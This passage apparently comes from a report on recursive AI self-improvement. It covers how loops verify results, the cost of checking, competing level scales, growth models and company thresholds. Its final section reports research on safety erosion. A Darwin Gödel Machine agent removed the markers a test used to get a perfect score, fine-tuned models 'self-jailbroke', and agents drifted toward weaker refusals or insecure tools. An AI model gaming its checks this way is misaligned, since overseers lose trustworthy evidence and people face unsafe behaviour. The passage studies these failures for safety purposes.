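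One way to build a test that wears out more slowly is to replace the perfect score with a mathematical limit. *The Endless Exam* (2026) asks models to construct mathematical objects that are as large or as small as possible. For a maximum, the share of the gap closed is

max(0, ln(*a*/*h*) / ln(*b*/*h*)),

where *a* is the model's result, *h* is a reference result and *b* is a bound that mathematicians have proved no construction can exceed. If the reference is 100, the bound is 400 and the model reaches 200, it has closed half of the gap, because it has doubled the reference once and would have to double it again to reach the bound. In 30 of the 64 problems with proven bounds, the reference is the best published result, so any score above zero is an advance on it. The true optimum may lie below the bound, however, so here too a perfect score may be unattainable.

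### Why software is ahead

Researchers have built far more self-improvement loops for software than for laboratory science, robotics or medicine. Testing a program takes few resources and gives a fairly certain result, and a bad change rarely does harm because the test can run on a copy.

How surely a loop can check its results depends on the kind of evaluator. In a survey of 1,250 papers, Wang, Qu and Chen rank four kinds from most to least reliable:

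1. *Formal verifiers*, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, never accept an invalid proof.
2. *Execution feedback* comes from running code or tests. It is reliable but incomplete, because a faulty program can pass every test that someone thought to write.
3. *Learned judges* are models that grade the work. They are limited by their own competence, and a loop can learn to please them.
4. *Intrinsic signals*, such as a model's confidence or the agreement among its own answers, are the cheapest and the easiest to fool. R-Zero's majority vote is one.

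The most reliable checks apply to the fewest tasks. A proof checker can't judge an essay, for example, while a model's confidence in its own answer is a less reliable check but can be used on any task. Wang, Qu and Chen find that self-improvement has been strongest where the checks are most reliable, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

An experiment the researchers describe shows that an intrinsic signal may achieve little. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. By the end, the amount of new information in each revision had fallen by 55 percent, as the models mostly reworded what they already had. A single outside check in the third round restored progress.

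Software tests can also provide more information than a pass or fail. In a small programming experiment, *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* compared two ways of finding a correct program among 2,187 candidates. Trying them in order took 1,094 checks on average. When each failed check also revealed an input that the program got wrong, the search could skip every candidate that would fail on the same input, and it needed only about 10 checks. It still had to compare the skipped candidates with the known failures, so the saving in total computation was smaller. A missed grasp or an unsuccessful treatment rarely shows so clearly what to try next.

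Tan and colleagues looked for the same relationship between checking and self-improvement across 22 fields. They ranked each field by how people verify its practical work, then counted the self-improvement loops that researchers had built in it. Their 55 loops fall into five groups:

| Method of checking | Fields | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or exact answers | Nine, including software engineering, competition mathematics and science exams | 41 |
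| Simulation | Interactive environments, engineering design | 10 |
| Reproducing a published result | Machine-learning research, single-cell genomics | 2 |
| Experiments with instruments | Robotic manipulation, wet-lab biology, materials science | 1 |
| Expert judgement | Law, medicine, history, philosophy, economics, classical languages | 1 |

Fields whose results were harder to check had fewer loops, with a rank correlation of −0.75. Models are also better at some fields than others, which could explain part of this pattern. In the 17 fields with a suitable measure of model ability, the correlation was −0.67 after adjusting for ability. Ability had a correlation of 0.45 with the number of loops after adjusting for difficulty of checking, but this could be chance with only 17 fields.

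These counts show where researchers have built loops, which may partly reflect who builds them. They are mostly programmers and machine-learning researchers, who know software best and already have benchmarks for it. Tan and colleagues also assigned the ranks themselves, and a loop that barely works counts as much as one that works well. Still, a lack of ability probably doesn't explain the empty fields. The ability scores for medicine, history, philosophy and economics range from 70.1 to 80.8 percent. Those scores come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models would probably do better.

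A field that depends on expert judgement can still contain tasks that are easy to check. The one loop in law sorts cases by criminal charge, a narrow task with a definite answer. ECG-RSI works on electrocardiograms and MedForge-RSI on faked medical images, and researchers can compare the output of both with labelled examples. Researchers looking for new uses for self-improvement should therefore start with such tasks rather than try to automate a whole profession.

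#### Robots, laboratories and patients

A robot's result is harder to check than a program's because the check depends on sensors. A gripper may register a successful grasp without detecting that the object is about to slip, and the loop then rewards the faulty movement. Each attempt takes robot time and wears down the hardware, and someone may have to put the object back before the next attempt. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes that an old version of the software is easy to restore but a broken object is not. The test conditions also change with practice because grippers wear and sensors lose their calibration.

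These difficulties limit robots' progress. According to the same survey, extra data that robots collect themselves often brings modest gains that level off and sometimes reverse. Physical systems have improved their behaviour and even their learning procedures, but none of the physical studies in the survey has isolated a gain due to recursion.

Laboratory science has similar costs, and an experiment can use up an irreplaceable sample. Tan and colleagues suggest testing each proposal in simulation, then on a cheap physical substitute, and only then on the real instrument, with a person approving any irreversible step. A laboratory that can run fifty experiments a month needs help choosing them more than it needs a system that proposes five thousand. Tan and colleagues expect automated laboratories to support physical self-improvement before robots in homes and streets do, because a laboratory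 instrument can carry out an experiment and measure the result.

Science also requires judging which questions are worth pursuing. In a study that Wang, Qu and Chen discuss, twelve frontier models assessed 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already rated for soundness. The models were consistently too optimistic. An improvement loop that relied on their judgement would probably run many experiments on weak ideas. Even a model that judged proposals accurately would not necessarily come up with good ones.

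In medicine, a bad change to an AI system can harm patients. A hospital can't try a hundred treatment rules on people the way a coding agent can test a hundred versions of itself overnight and discard them all. The benefit or harm of a treatment may also take months to appear. Feedback is easier to get from old patient records, but they contain outcomes only for the treatments that doctors chose, and sicker patients often received different treatments from healthier ones. This makes the records more useful for teaching a system to recognise a disease than for showing whether a new treatment rule is better.

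### The cost of checking

Even in software, most of the effort of improvement goes into checking. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) tested agents on a continuing series of tasks and counted every token, including those used on changes the agents never adopted. The "tax" is the number of tokens used for improvement, separate from those used for the tasks themselves.

Three of the tested methods, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, repeatedly run candidate versions on earlier tasks to decide which version to keep. These checks used 74.8, 78.1 and 93.6 percent of the methods' improvement tokens, respectively, or about 48, 54 and 61 percent of all their tokens. In one experiment, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens retesting old versions and 182 million on the 89 tasks it was assigned.

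In a much simpler method, an agent could revise a short note of lessons from its failures after every four tasks, and it used the new note without testing it. In all four combinations of model and benchmark, this agent matched or beat the accuracy of the other three methods, and it used 65.6 to 71.0 percent fewer tokens on average. On one set of 89 terminal tasks, it solved 78.7 percent with 215 million tokens, one task more than Meta-Harness, which solved 77.5 percent with 763 million.

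The result is strong evidence against checking that uses many tokens on short runs of work, but it may not hold for long ones. In the same experiment, Meta-Harness used 184 million tokens to carry out the tasks, while the agent with the note used 214 million. If Meta-Harness stopped searching for improvements and kept saving tokens at that rate, it would take about 1,700 tasks to make up for the 578 million tokens it had used on improvement. The longest series in the study had 89 tasks, and the repository agents started afresh after every 15.

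Token counts may also overstate the difference in cost. About 98 percent of the improvement tokens for Meta-Harness and EvoSkill were input, and providers often charge less for input that a model has recently processed. Zhang and colleagues tested only coding and terminal tasks, with two models and one order of the terminal tasks, so repeated runs could change the comparison.

Another way to save time is to skip some checks. During its search, ELITE compares candidates' code, combines the compatible parts and checks that the result runs, without scoring the candidates on tasks. According to 虎嗅网, its search was about 8.8 times as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, with a final score 1.1 percentage points lower, and 3.2 times as fast as the Huxley-Gödel Machine's, with a final score 2.7 percentage points lower. The researchers still needed a benchmark at the end to tell whether the finished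 agent had improved.

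## How other scales grade the same systems

AIDE² is a candidate for Level 5 on the Chinese researchers' scale, but its developer, Weco AI, claims only Level 1 for it on the company's own scale. The ratings don't conflict, because the researchers' scale measures how much of the improvement process a system directs, while Weco's measures how well the improvement works. At least four other schemes that appeared in 2026 sort the same systems in other ways.

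### Weco's four levels

In AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which does research tasks such as training models and speeding up programs for graphics chips. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, the system ran unattended for eight days and 100 rounds, rejected about 90 percent of the proposed changes and kept seven versions, each stronger than the last. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that the strongest version matched or beat a research agent hand-built by engineers.

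Weco's levels, which it published in July 2026, are:

- **Level 0:** AI can run the improvement loop, but people improve the system faster by hand.
- **Level 1:** Self-improvement is better value than human research and development.
- **Level 2:** The improved agent is also a better improver.
- **Level 3:** Progress keeps accelerating on the same budget.

Weco's Level 1 is an economic threshold. A system could drop back to Weco's Level 0 without any change to its code if computing became more expensive or engineers got better tools. The evidence that AIDE² has crossed it is that eight days of its work beat about two years of tuning by engineers. This comparison isn't decisive, because the engineers probably spent part of those two years working out how to build such an agent at all, and with weaker models.

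Weco's Level 2 corresponds to improver gain, and Weco tested for it. The team gave the outer role to one of the agents that AIDE² had discovered, then to the hand-built agent, and ran each three times from the same starting point. Chen and colleagues report final scores of 0.780 and 0.782. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, the discovered agent progressed faster but did not get further. Weco called the result inconclusive and did not claim its Level 2. Faster progress is still useful to someone who can run only a few rounds, and a swap test with a smaller budget might have favoured the discovered agent.

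AIDE² is also hard to place on the Chinese scale. Srikanth and colleagues call the loop recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the inner agent that the next round edits. But in the main run, the outer agent did all the editing. The main run therefore does not meet Level 5, which requires later rounds to use an altered improvement procedure. It looks more like Level 2, since the outer agent chose the changes while Weco supplied the tasks. The case for Level 5 is that the inner agent is itself a researcher, so an improved version can take over the outer role, as one did in the separate test.

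### Scales of what changes

In a survey, Kaiqi Wang and colleagues grade agents by what an update changes, from the agent's outputs (L0) to its evaluation criteria (L4). Chen and colleagues note that the survey matches each level to outside audits and controls. Tencent Hy's *New Research on Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), which introduced the survey in August, gives the underlying principle that "no update should control the only evidence used to accept itself."

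An agent reaches L4, the top of this scale, by changing its own evaluator, which people may still protect from changes at Level 5 of the preprint's scale. The bug-fixing agent would reach L4 if it rewrote its own test suite, even if it only made the tests easier and could not change its improvement procedure. A high grade is therefore less an achievement than a sign that the agent needs stronger outside checks. AIDE² would fall short of L4 because scores that the agent never sees determine which versions are kept. The Red Queen Gödel Machine would reach L4 because it revises its evaluators along with its agents. Its developers check each new evaluator against a fixed reference, in line with the survey's principle.

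Zhou and colleagues' scale for robots combines two criteria, what the robot updates and how far the gain reaches:

| | Robot updates only how it performs tasks | Robot also updates how it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on one task | L1 | L2 |
| Gain across several tasks | L3 | L4 |

L0 is for systems that retain no change of their own. L5 requires everything in L4, and the robot's improver must also win a series of independently judged swap tests. Zhou and colleagues found no published work that meets this standard.

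The levels from L1 to L4 are not cumulative, because a system can be at L3 without meeting the criteria for L2. For example, a robot that learns to pick up mugs, boxes and tools through a fixed training routine is at L3. One that revises its own training routine, but has shown gains only on mugs, is at L2. Which is more advanced depends on whether the buyer wants a versatile robot or wants to study how robots learn.

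AIDE² can't be placed on this scale, which covers only gains from changes based on what happened when a robot acted, in the real world or in a physics simulator. Without that condition, AIDE²'s main run would be at L3. The gains carried over to tasks the loop had never used, but the outer agent did not change.

The survey of 1,250 papers that ranked evaluators by reliability maps papers along two axes instead of assigning levels. The first axis is what the system improves, which can be its behaviour in use, its training, its evaluator or the research process. The second is how closed the loop is, from constant human involvement to none. AIDE² belongs with the systems that improve the research process, close to the fully closed end. That position doesn't indicate whether it is better than a system elsewhere on the map.

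The survey used keyword rules on titles and abstracts to place the papers. This is practical for 1,250 papers, but it can reproduce exaggerations in the titles and abstracts. For example, the title of a paper on a system called HELIX says that a model and its harness evolve together, but according to its limitations section, the researchers did not train an updated model. Chen and colleagues found a gap between the stated and the tested scope in 30 percent of RSI studies, and in 55 percent of a smaller sample that people checked. The map is therefore more useful for seeing where research is concentrated than for judging any one system.

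### Levels of evidence

The rubric in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* grades claims by what an experiment has established:

| Level | Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The robot adapts within a task | Feedback changes the current attempt, and the change disappears at the next reset |
| L1 | The robot has gained a lasting capability | A retained change helps in later, independent attempts |
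| L2 | The robot has revised its improvement process | Later updates use the revision |
| L3 | The revised process is better | It produces larger gains from the same start, with matched resources and independent tests |

Suppose a robot keeps dropping smooth objects. If it trains on its failed grasps and later drops fewer, that is evidence for L1. If it detects that its training data contains few examples of slipping, changes how it collects data and keeps using the new method, that is evidence for L2. L3 would require a swap test between the old method and the new one.

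The reset has to be defined in advance. Suppose a robot remembers that a cup is slippery until someone switches the robot off. If switching it off counts as the reset, the robot has adapted only within a task. If the reset is just a fresh cup on the table, the memory survives the reset and could support L1.

AIDE²'s grade under the rubric depends on which component counts as the learner, meaning the part that is supposed to get better. If the learner is the research agent, the main run supports L1, because the agent improved while its improver stayed the same. But the research agent also trains models. If those models are the learners, the agent is their improver, and the run supports at least L2 because AIDE² revised an improver that later work uses. The rubric allows both readings because it classifies a component by how the system uses it. The swap test between outer agents is necessary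 only under the first reading, so anyone grading a claim about AIDE² first has to know which component is the learner.

虎嗅网 offers a simpler version for general readers, with four conditions: lasting improvement, a loop that runs by itself within set limits, an improver that gets better (which it calls "ignition"), and gains that remain robust and controllable. It says existing systems meet the first two, but there is not yet enough public evidence for the third. AIDE² fits that description because it retained seven versions, but its improver did not clearly win in testing.

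### Scores of research ability

Two indices with "RSI" in their names grade models rather than improvement loops. One is OpenAI's RSI Index, a partly undisclosed "self-improvement" test on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7 percent.

Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* is easier to interpret because its tasks are public. A model has 12 to 30 hours to work alone on each of four problems:

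- **Compression:** shrink 100 megabytes of Wikipedia as much as possible.
- **Language-model training:** improve the program that trains a small model.
- **Harness engineering:** improve the software around a model that grades web applications.
- **Post-training:** make an existing model better at financial questions.

On each task, 0 is the starting point, 0.5 is a reference result and 1 is the theoretical best. The reference is a published result, the agreement between two human graders or the score of a stronger model, depending on the task, so 0.5 does not always mean human level. The index is the average of the four scores. The current table covers 27 models, including these:

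| Model | Compression | Training | Harness | Post-training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

GPT-5.5 averages between 0.16 and 0.17, so GPT-5.6 Sol ranks ahead of it on both indices. The best models have exceeded the published reference in language-model training, mostly by combining and tuning known techniques.

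Post-training is the task closest to the usual idea of AI improving AI. Only seven of the 27 models raised the score of the model they received, while 18 returned a worse one. Claude Fable 5.1 trained two new versions, rejected both after its own checks, and submitted the original weights with better instructions, which raised the score from 35.4 to 40.0 percent.

Vals AI ran each model only once per task, so small differences may be due to chance. In harness engineering, a single harness built by Qwen 3.8 Max scored from 70.7 to 74.6 percent across three evaluations. That spread is nearly as large as Claude Opus 4.5's lead over the much newer Claude Opus 5.

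A high score on either index does not give a model a level on the Chinese scale. In the post-training task, for example, the model trains a different model and does not change itself. But the task has several features of a swap test, because every model is given the same weights to train and the same budget, and the results are scored on held-out questions. If a system built its own successor, the two could take the task several times each, and a better result for the successor would be evidence of improver gain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.5 percent against 42.2 for Claude Opus 5, but this isn't evidence of improver gain, because the table doesn't show how much of the newer model's ability came from the older model's work and how much from Anthropic's staff.

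### Autonomy or evidence

Engineers can apply an autonomy scale early and with little effort. They can tell from a system's design whether a person or the system is meant to choose the tasks, the changes and the procedure, then check the logs to see whether it worked that way. The grade also shows which decisions people still make, which a benchmark score does not. Two coding agents might both fix 60 percent of bugs, but if one writes its own practice tasks, its engineers have to check those tasks as well as the results.

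The weakness of an autonomy scale is that developers can raise a system's grade by letting it make a decision, even if it makes that decision badly. If the bug-fixing agent's engineers let it write its own practice bugs, it moves from Level 2 to Level 3, even if those bugs are so easy that it stops improving.

An evidence scale prevents this because no design can meet its upper levels without an experiment. Weco had an agent that could take the outer role, which counts in its favour on an autonomy scale. On Weco's own evidence scale, the company could claim only Level 1 because the experiment produced no winner. Evidence scales also make it easier to compare systems that work in different ways, since the swap test is the same whether a system changes its code or its weights.

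A low grade on an evidence scale means that nobody has shown more, which is a poor basis for assuming that the system can do no more. Evidence takes a lot of resources to produce, and a system will keep a low grade, however good its improver is, if its laboratory never runs a swap test or runs one in secret. A system's grade can also rise when someone publishes a test, although the system hasn't changed.

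Which scale to use usually depends on the decision someone has to make. In the table below, the grades for AIDE² on the first two scales come from the preprint and Weco. The other grades come from applying each scale's definitions to the main run.

| Scale | What it measures | AIDE² | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preprint, Levels 1 to 5 | Decisions the system makes about its own improvement | Candidate for Level 5 | Finding out what people still control |
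| Weco, Levels 0 to 3 | Whether self-improvement pays, then whether it feeds on itself | Level 1 | Deciding whether to fund a loop |
| Kaiqi Wang and colleagues, L0 to L4 | What an update changes | Below L4 | Choosing an outside audit |
| Zhou and colleagues, L0 to L5 | What a robot updates and how far the gain reaches | None (L3 without the physical condition) | Comparing robots that learn |
| *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, L0 to L3 | Strength of evidence for a claim | L1, or at least L2 if the learners are the models it trains | Checking a published claim |
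| Map of 1,250 papers | What improves and how closed the loop is | Research process, nearly closed | Surveying the field |
| OpenAI and Vals indices | A model's research ability | None | Choosing a model to run a loop |

A developer who wants to describe a system fully needs one grade for autonomy and one for evidence. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* does something close to this. It places its robotics loop on the preprint's scale, and it calls a gain self-improvement only where a control series provides a baseline. A similar description of AIDE² would be "people set the tasks, the outer agent stayed fixed, the product improved, and a test of the improver was inconclusive".

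## What a level says about speed and danger

A system's level does not determine how fast it improves. The pace depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, how soon it helps, and how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

### A closed loop that slows down

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines these quantities in a model of a whole research operation, including any people who work in it. Its central number works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

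*R* = χ*a* / σ

The gain *a* is how strongly a small improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later research if none of the effect were lost. Some of it is lost because changes fail their tests, wait for review or never reach the next model, and χ, between 0 and 1, is the share that remains. σ is the rate at which research gets harder as AI advances. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if *R* is above 1, while the effect fades from cycle to cycle if *R* is below 1.

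Suppose a loop is completely closed and loses nothing, so χ is 1, and let *a* be 3. Let *x* be progress towards the limit of current methods, from 0 at the start to 1 at the limit. In one of Burtsev's settings σ is 2/(1 − *x*), which gives *R* = 1.5 × (1 − *x*). Ignoring delay, the pace relative to the start is (1 − *x*)² × e^(3*x*):

| Progress towards the limit | *R* | Pace with the closed loop | Pace with no feedback |
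|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One third | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.44 |
| One half | 0.75 | 1.12 | 0.25 |
| Four fifths | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

The loop speeds up by 21 percent and then slows, even though no person restrains it. But halfway to the limit, it is moving more than four times as fast as it would without feedback. A new kind of model could raise the limit and start another speedup.

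Burtsev keeps χ separate from autonomy. A laboratory can have a high χ with many people in the loop if they evaluate and adopt AI's contributions efficiently, while a highly autonomous system has a low χ if most of its changes fail. If human review halves the gain but the laboratory has a much better model, with an *a* of 12, *R* starts at 3, twice the figure for the closed loop.

Speed also depends on how long an improvement takes to produce better research. If *R* is 1.5 and this delay is six months, a small lead takes at least about ten months to double, no matter how many computers the laboratory buys. A Level 4 system might shorten the delay because it can use what it learns without waiting for the next release.

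A level assigned to one system also does not account for what laboratories learn from each other. Suppose two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances. Their combined *R* is 1.1, so improvements grow across the pair even though they would fade in either laboratory alone.

Nobody has measured *a*, χ and σ for a real laboratory, and the model's results are very sensitive to them. When Burtsev raised *a* from 0.5 to 15 and kept the other settings fixed, the time from general AI to superintelligence fell from 53 years to less than six months. The model's dates are only illustrations, but it helps show what researchers need to measure.

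### What would keep an acceleration going

I. J. Good expected an intelligence explosion once machines could design better machines. But as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show, even full automation of AI research need not speed it up, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if progress keeps speeding up with no growth in staff or computing power. That requires

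return to research × research effort gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues put the first factor at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points, so the third factor is about 6.5. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the second factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means that each extra point must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent. From engineers' reports of their own speed-ups, they estimate that the figure has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared. The product of the three factors is then about 0.6, which is too low, although they find that the figure has been rising.

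The threshold is uncertain because total research effort may be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort grew sixfold a year while algorithms still improved only threefold, the first factor would fall to about 0.6 and each point would have to add about 25 percent.

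When AI helps with some parts of AI development more than others, progress can come in what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use 50 units of computing. If AI makes the second stage ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Eliminating the second stage entirely would only reduce the total to 50, so progress stalls until AI can also help with the first. Tom's Hardware reports a large gain on one such component, in an internal Anthropic test that asks a model to speed up training code. Models made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's overall progress has sped up by far less.

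An acceleration might also be limited to work that is easy to check, such as optimising algorithms, coding and parts of mathematics. AI research could then advance quickly while most of the economy changed slowly. But two of the economists say in a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

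### The pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct measurement of the pace at a leading company. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the real multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

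The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025 its scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

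The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the results from public models alone. That explanation is hard to defend once unreleased models are included, and adding the recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

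METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

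Outsiders can't properly check these judgements. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the assessment as commissioned by Anthropic, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. The 80 percent estimate deserves weight because METR saw the data, but it is an informed guess that readers have to take largely on trust.

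If the overall pace of progress has doubled, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If each supplied half of the earlier growth, algorithms alone would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and computing power stays the same, a threefold gain requires nine times (3²) as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easiest improvements are already gone.

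Anthropic's staff report a gain of about twelve times, which seems to fit, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and criticised the staff survey for its small sample and wording, noting that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Counting code is no better as a measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

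### How well a model chooses experiments

Even when AI writes the code, people still have to decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI makes those decisions on eight research tasks, including choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end graphics chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions, and their best attempt on each task became the standard for judging the model.

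The multiplier is a ratio of computing times. If the best expert reached a score after 40 hours and a model reached it after 20, the model's multiplier would be 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A model's attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

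The quality of the final results did not accelerate in this way. It doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, so recent models were mainly reaching good results sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found that none contained an invented component and most of the better ones combined known methods. But the experts hadn't invented anything either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

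The experts were better at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest of them measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A self-improving system that rarely repeated experiments would be prone to keeping changes that had scored well by chance. Models also depended on having a clear score to aim at. On four tasks with the scoring rule hidden, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

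*TasteVal* therefore supports the idea that AI can speed up experimental research, at least where feedback is fast and clean, but it provides little evidence about choosing which problems deserve attention. This gap matters for forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because real AI research uses far more computing power and has messier goals.

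### Company thresholds

AI companies have their own thresholds for automated research, intended to trigger stronger safeguards, but none uses the preprint's levels. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold in its July 2026 policy when overall progress reaches, or looks set to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, not from more computing power or other inputs.

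OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two thresholds for self-improvement, "High" and "Critical". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also has two, one for acceleration and one for automation.

| Company | Threshold | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Speed and its cause |
| OpenAI, High | As much help as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Added labour |
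| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, sustained for months | Ability or speed |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Speed |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost | Replacement of staff and cost |

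A system at a low level can still cross a speed threshold. Suppose engineers choose every change to a model and its training, while thousands of AI agents write the code and run the experiments. This process is at Level 1 because people make all the decisions about improvement. But if the agents do in a week what used to take a month, the company could double its pace. METR made a similar point in its May review, which said Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before full automation.

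Anthropic may be an example. Its engineers direct and review much of the code that Claude writes, so that part of its development is at Level 1, with some work at higher levels. In August, the company said publicly that its research was not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version, and METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had also become less confident in its judgement because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements.

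In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By then Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Because the central estimate is so close to two, whether the threshold has been crossed depends partly on which earlier period and which models are counted. A laboratory that had only just doubled its pace would still be well short of OpenAI's speed test for Critical.

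A Level 5 system may not meet any of the thresholds. If it qualifies for Level 5 only because of its structure, it may be no better at finding improvements than before, so it won't necessarily speed up any laboratory. Even a Level 5 agent that could replace a research team would not meet Google DeepMind's automation threshold if it cost ten times as much as the team.

Speed thresholds and levels therefore indicate different dangers. After a company crosses a speed threshold, people have less time to notice and respond to problems, whatever the system's level. A system that moves up a level starts making a decision that people used to make, so its developers need a new way to catch bad decisions.

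### Losing safety one update at a time

Training that has nothing to do with safety can make a model less safe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that further training on ordinary, harmless data could weaken a model's refusals, though less than training on harmful data did. Yong and Bach later found that after training on harmless mathematics or programming problems, some reasoning models began to answer dangerous requests after generating a justification, such as that the user had a good reason for asking. Adding a small amount of safety training greatly reduced the problem.

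In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) lists this "self-jailbreaking" among recent failures that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated. It is a particular concern at Level 3, where the system chooses its own training material. A loop like R-Zero rewards only agreement on mathematics problems, so its reward does not encourage examples that preserve the model's caution.

An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay the same. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2025) describes some agents that became less likely to refuse harmful requests as they accumulated memories of past tasks, and others that built or reused tools with security flaws. A customer-service agent, for instance, can learn from its ratings that refunds please customers and start offering them to people who haven't asked. Level 4 systems are especially exposed to this risk because they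 keep changing after the developer's last safety test.

A Level 5 system may also weaken the check itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers saw this when they asked it to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect such claims. The developers caught it because they had kept a record of every version's changes.

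Small losses in safety can add up even when every update passes a safety test. Suppose an agent refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests, and its developers accept any update that is no more than one point worse than the version before. If each update lowers the refusal rate by one point, all of them pass, and after 20 updates the agent refuses only 78. Comparing every version with the original would stop the loop at the second update. The test also needs enough requests. With 200, chance alone moves the measured rate by about a point, so a single round of testing would often miss a one-point loss.

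The remedy is to give safety its own protected test and run it on every retained change, including changes to memory and tools. The test takes computing time and slows the loop, so a laboratory racing competitors has a reason to drop it.

### Whether to aim for Level 5

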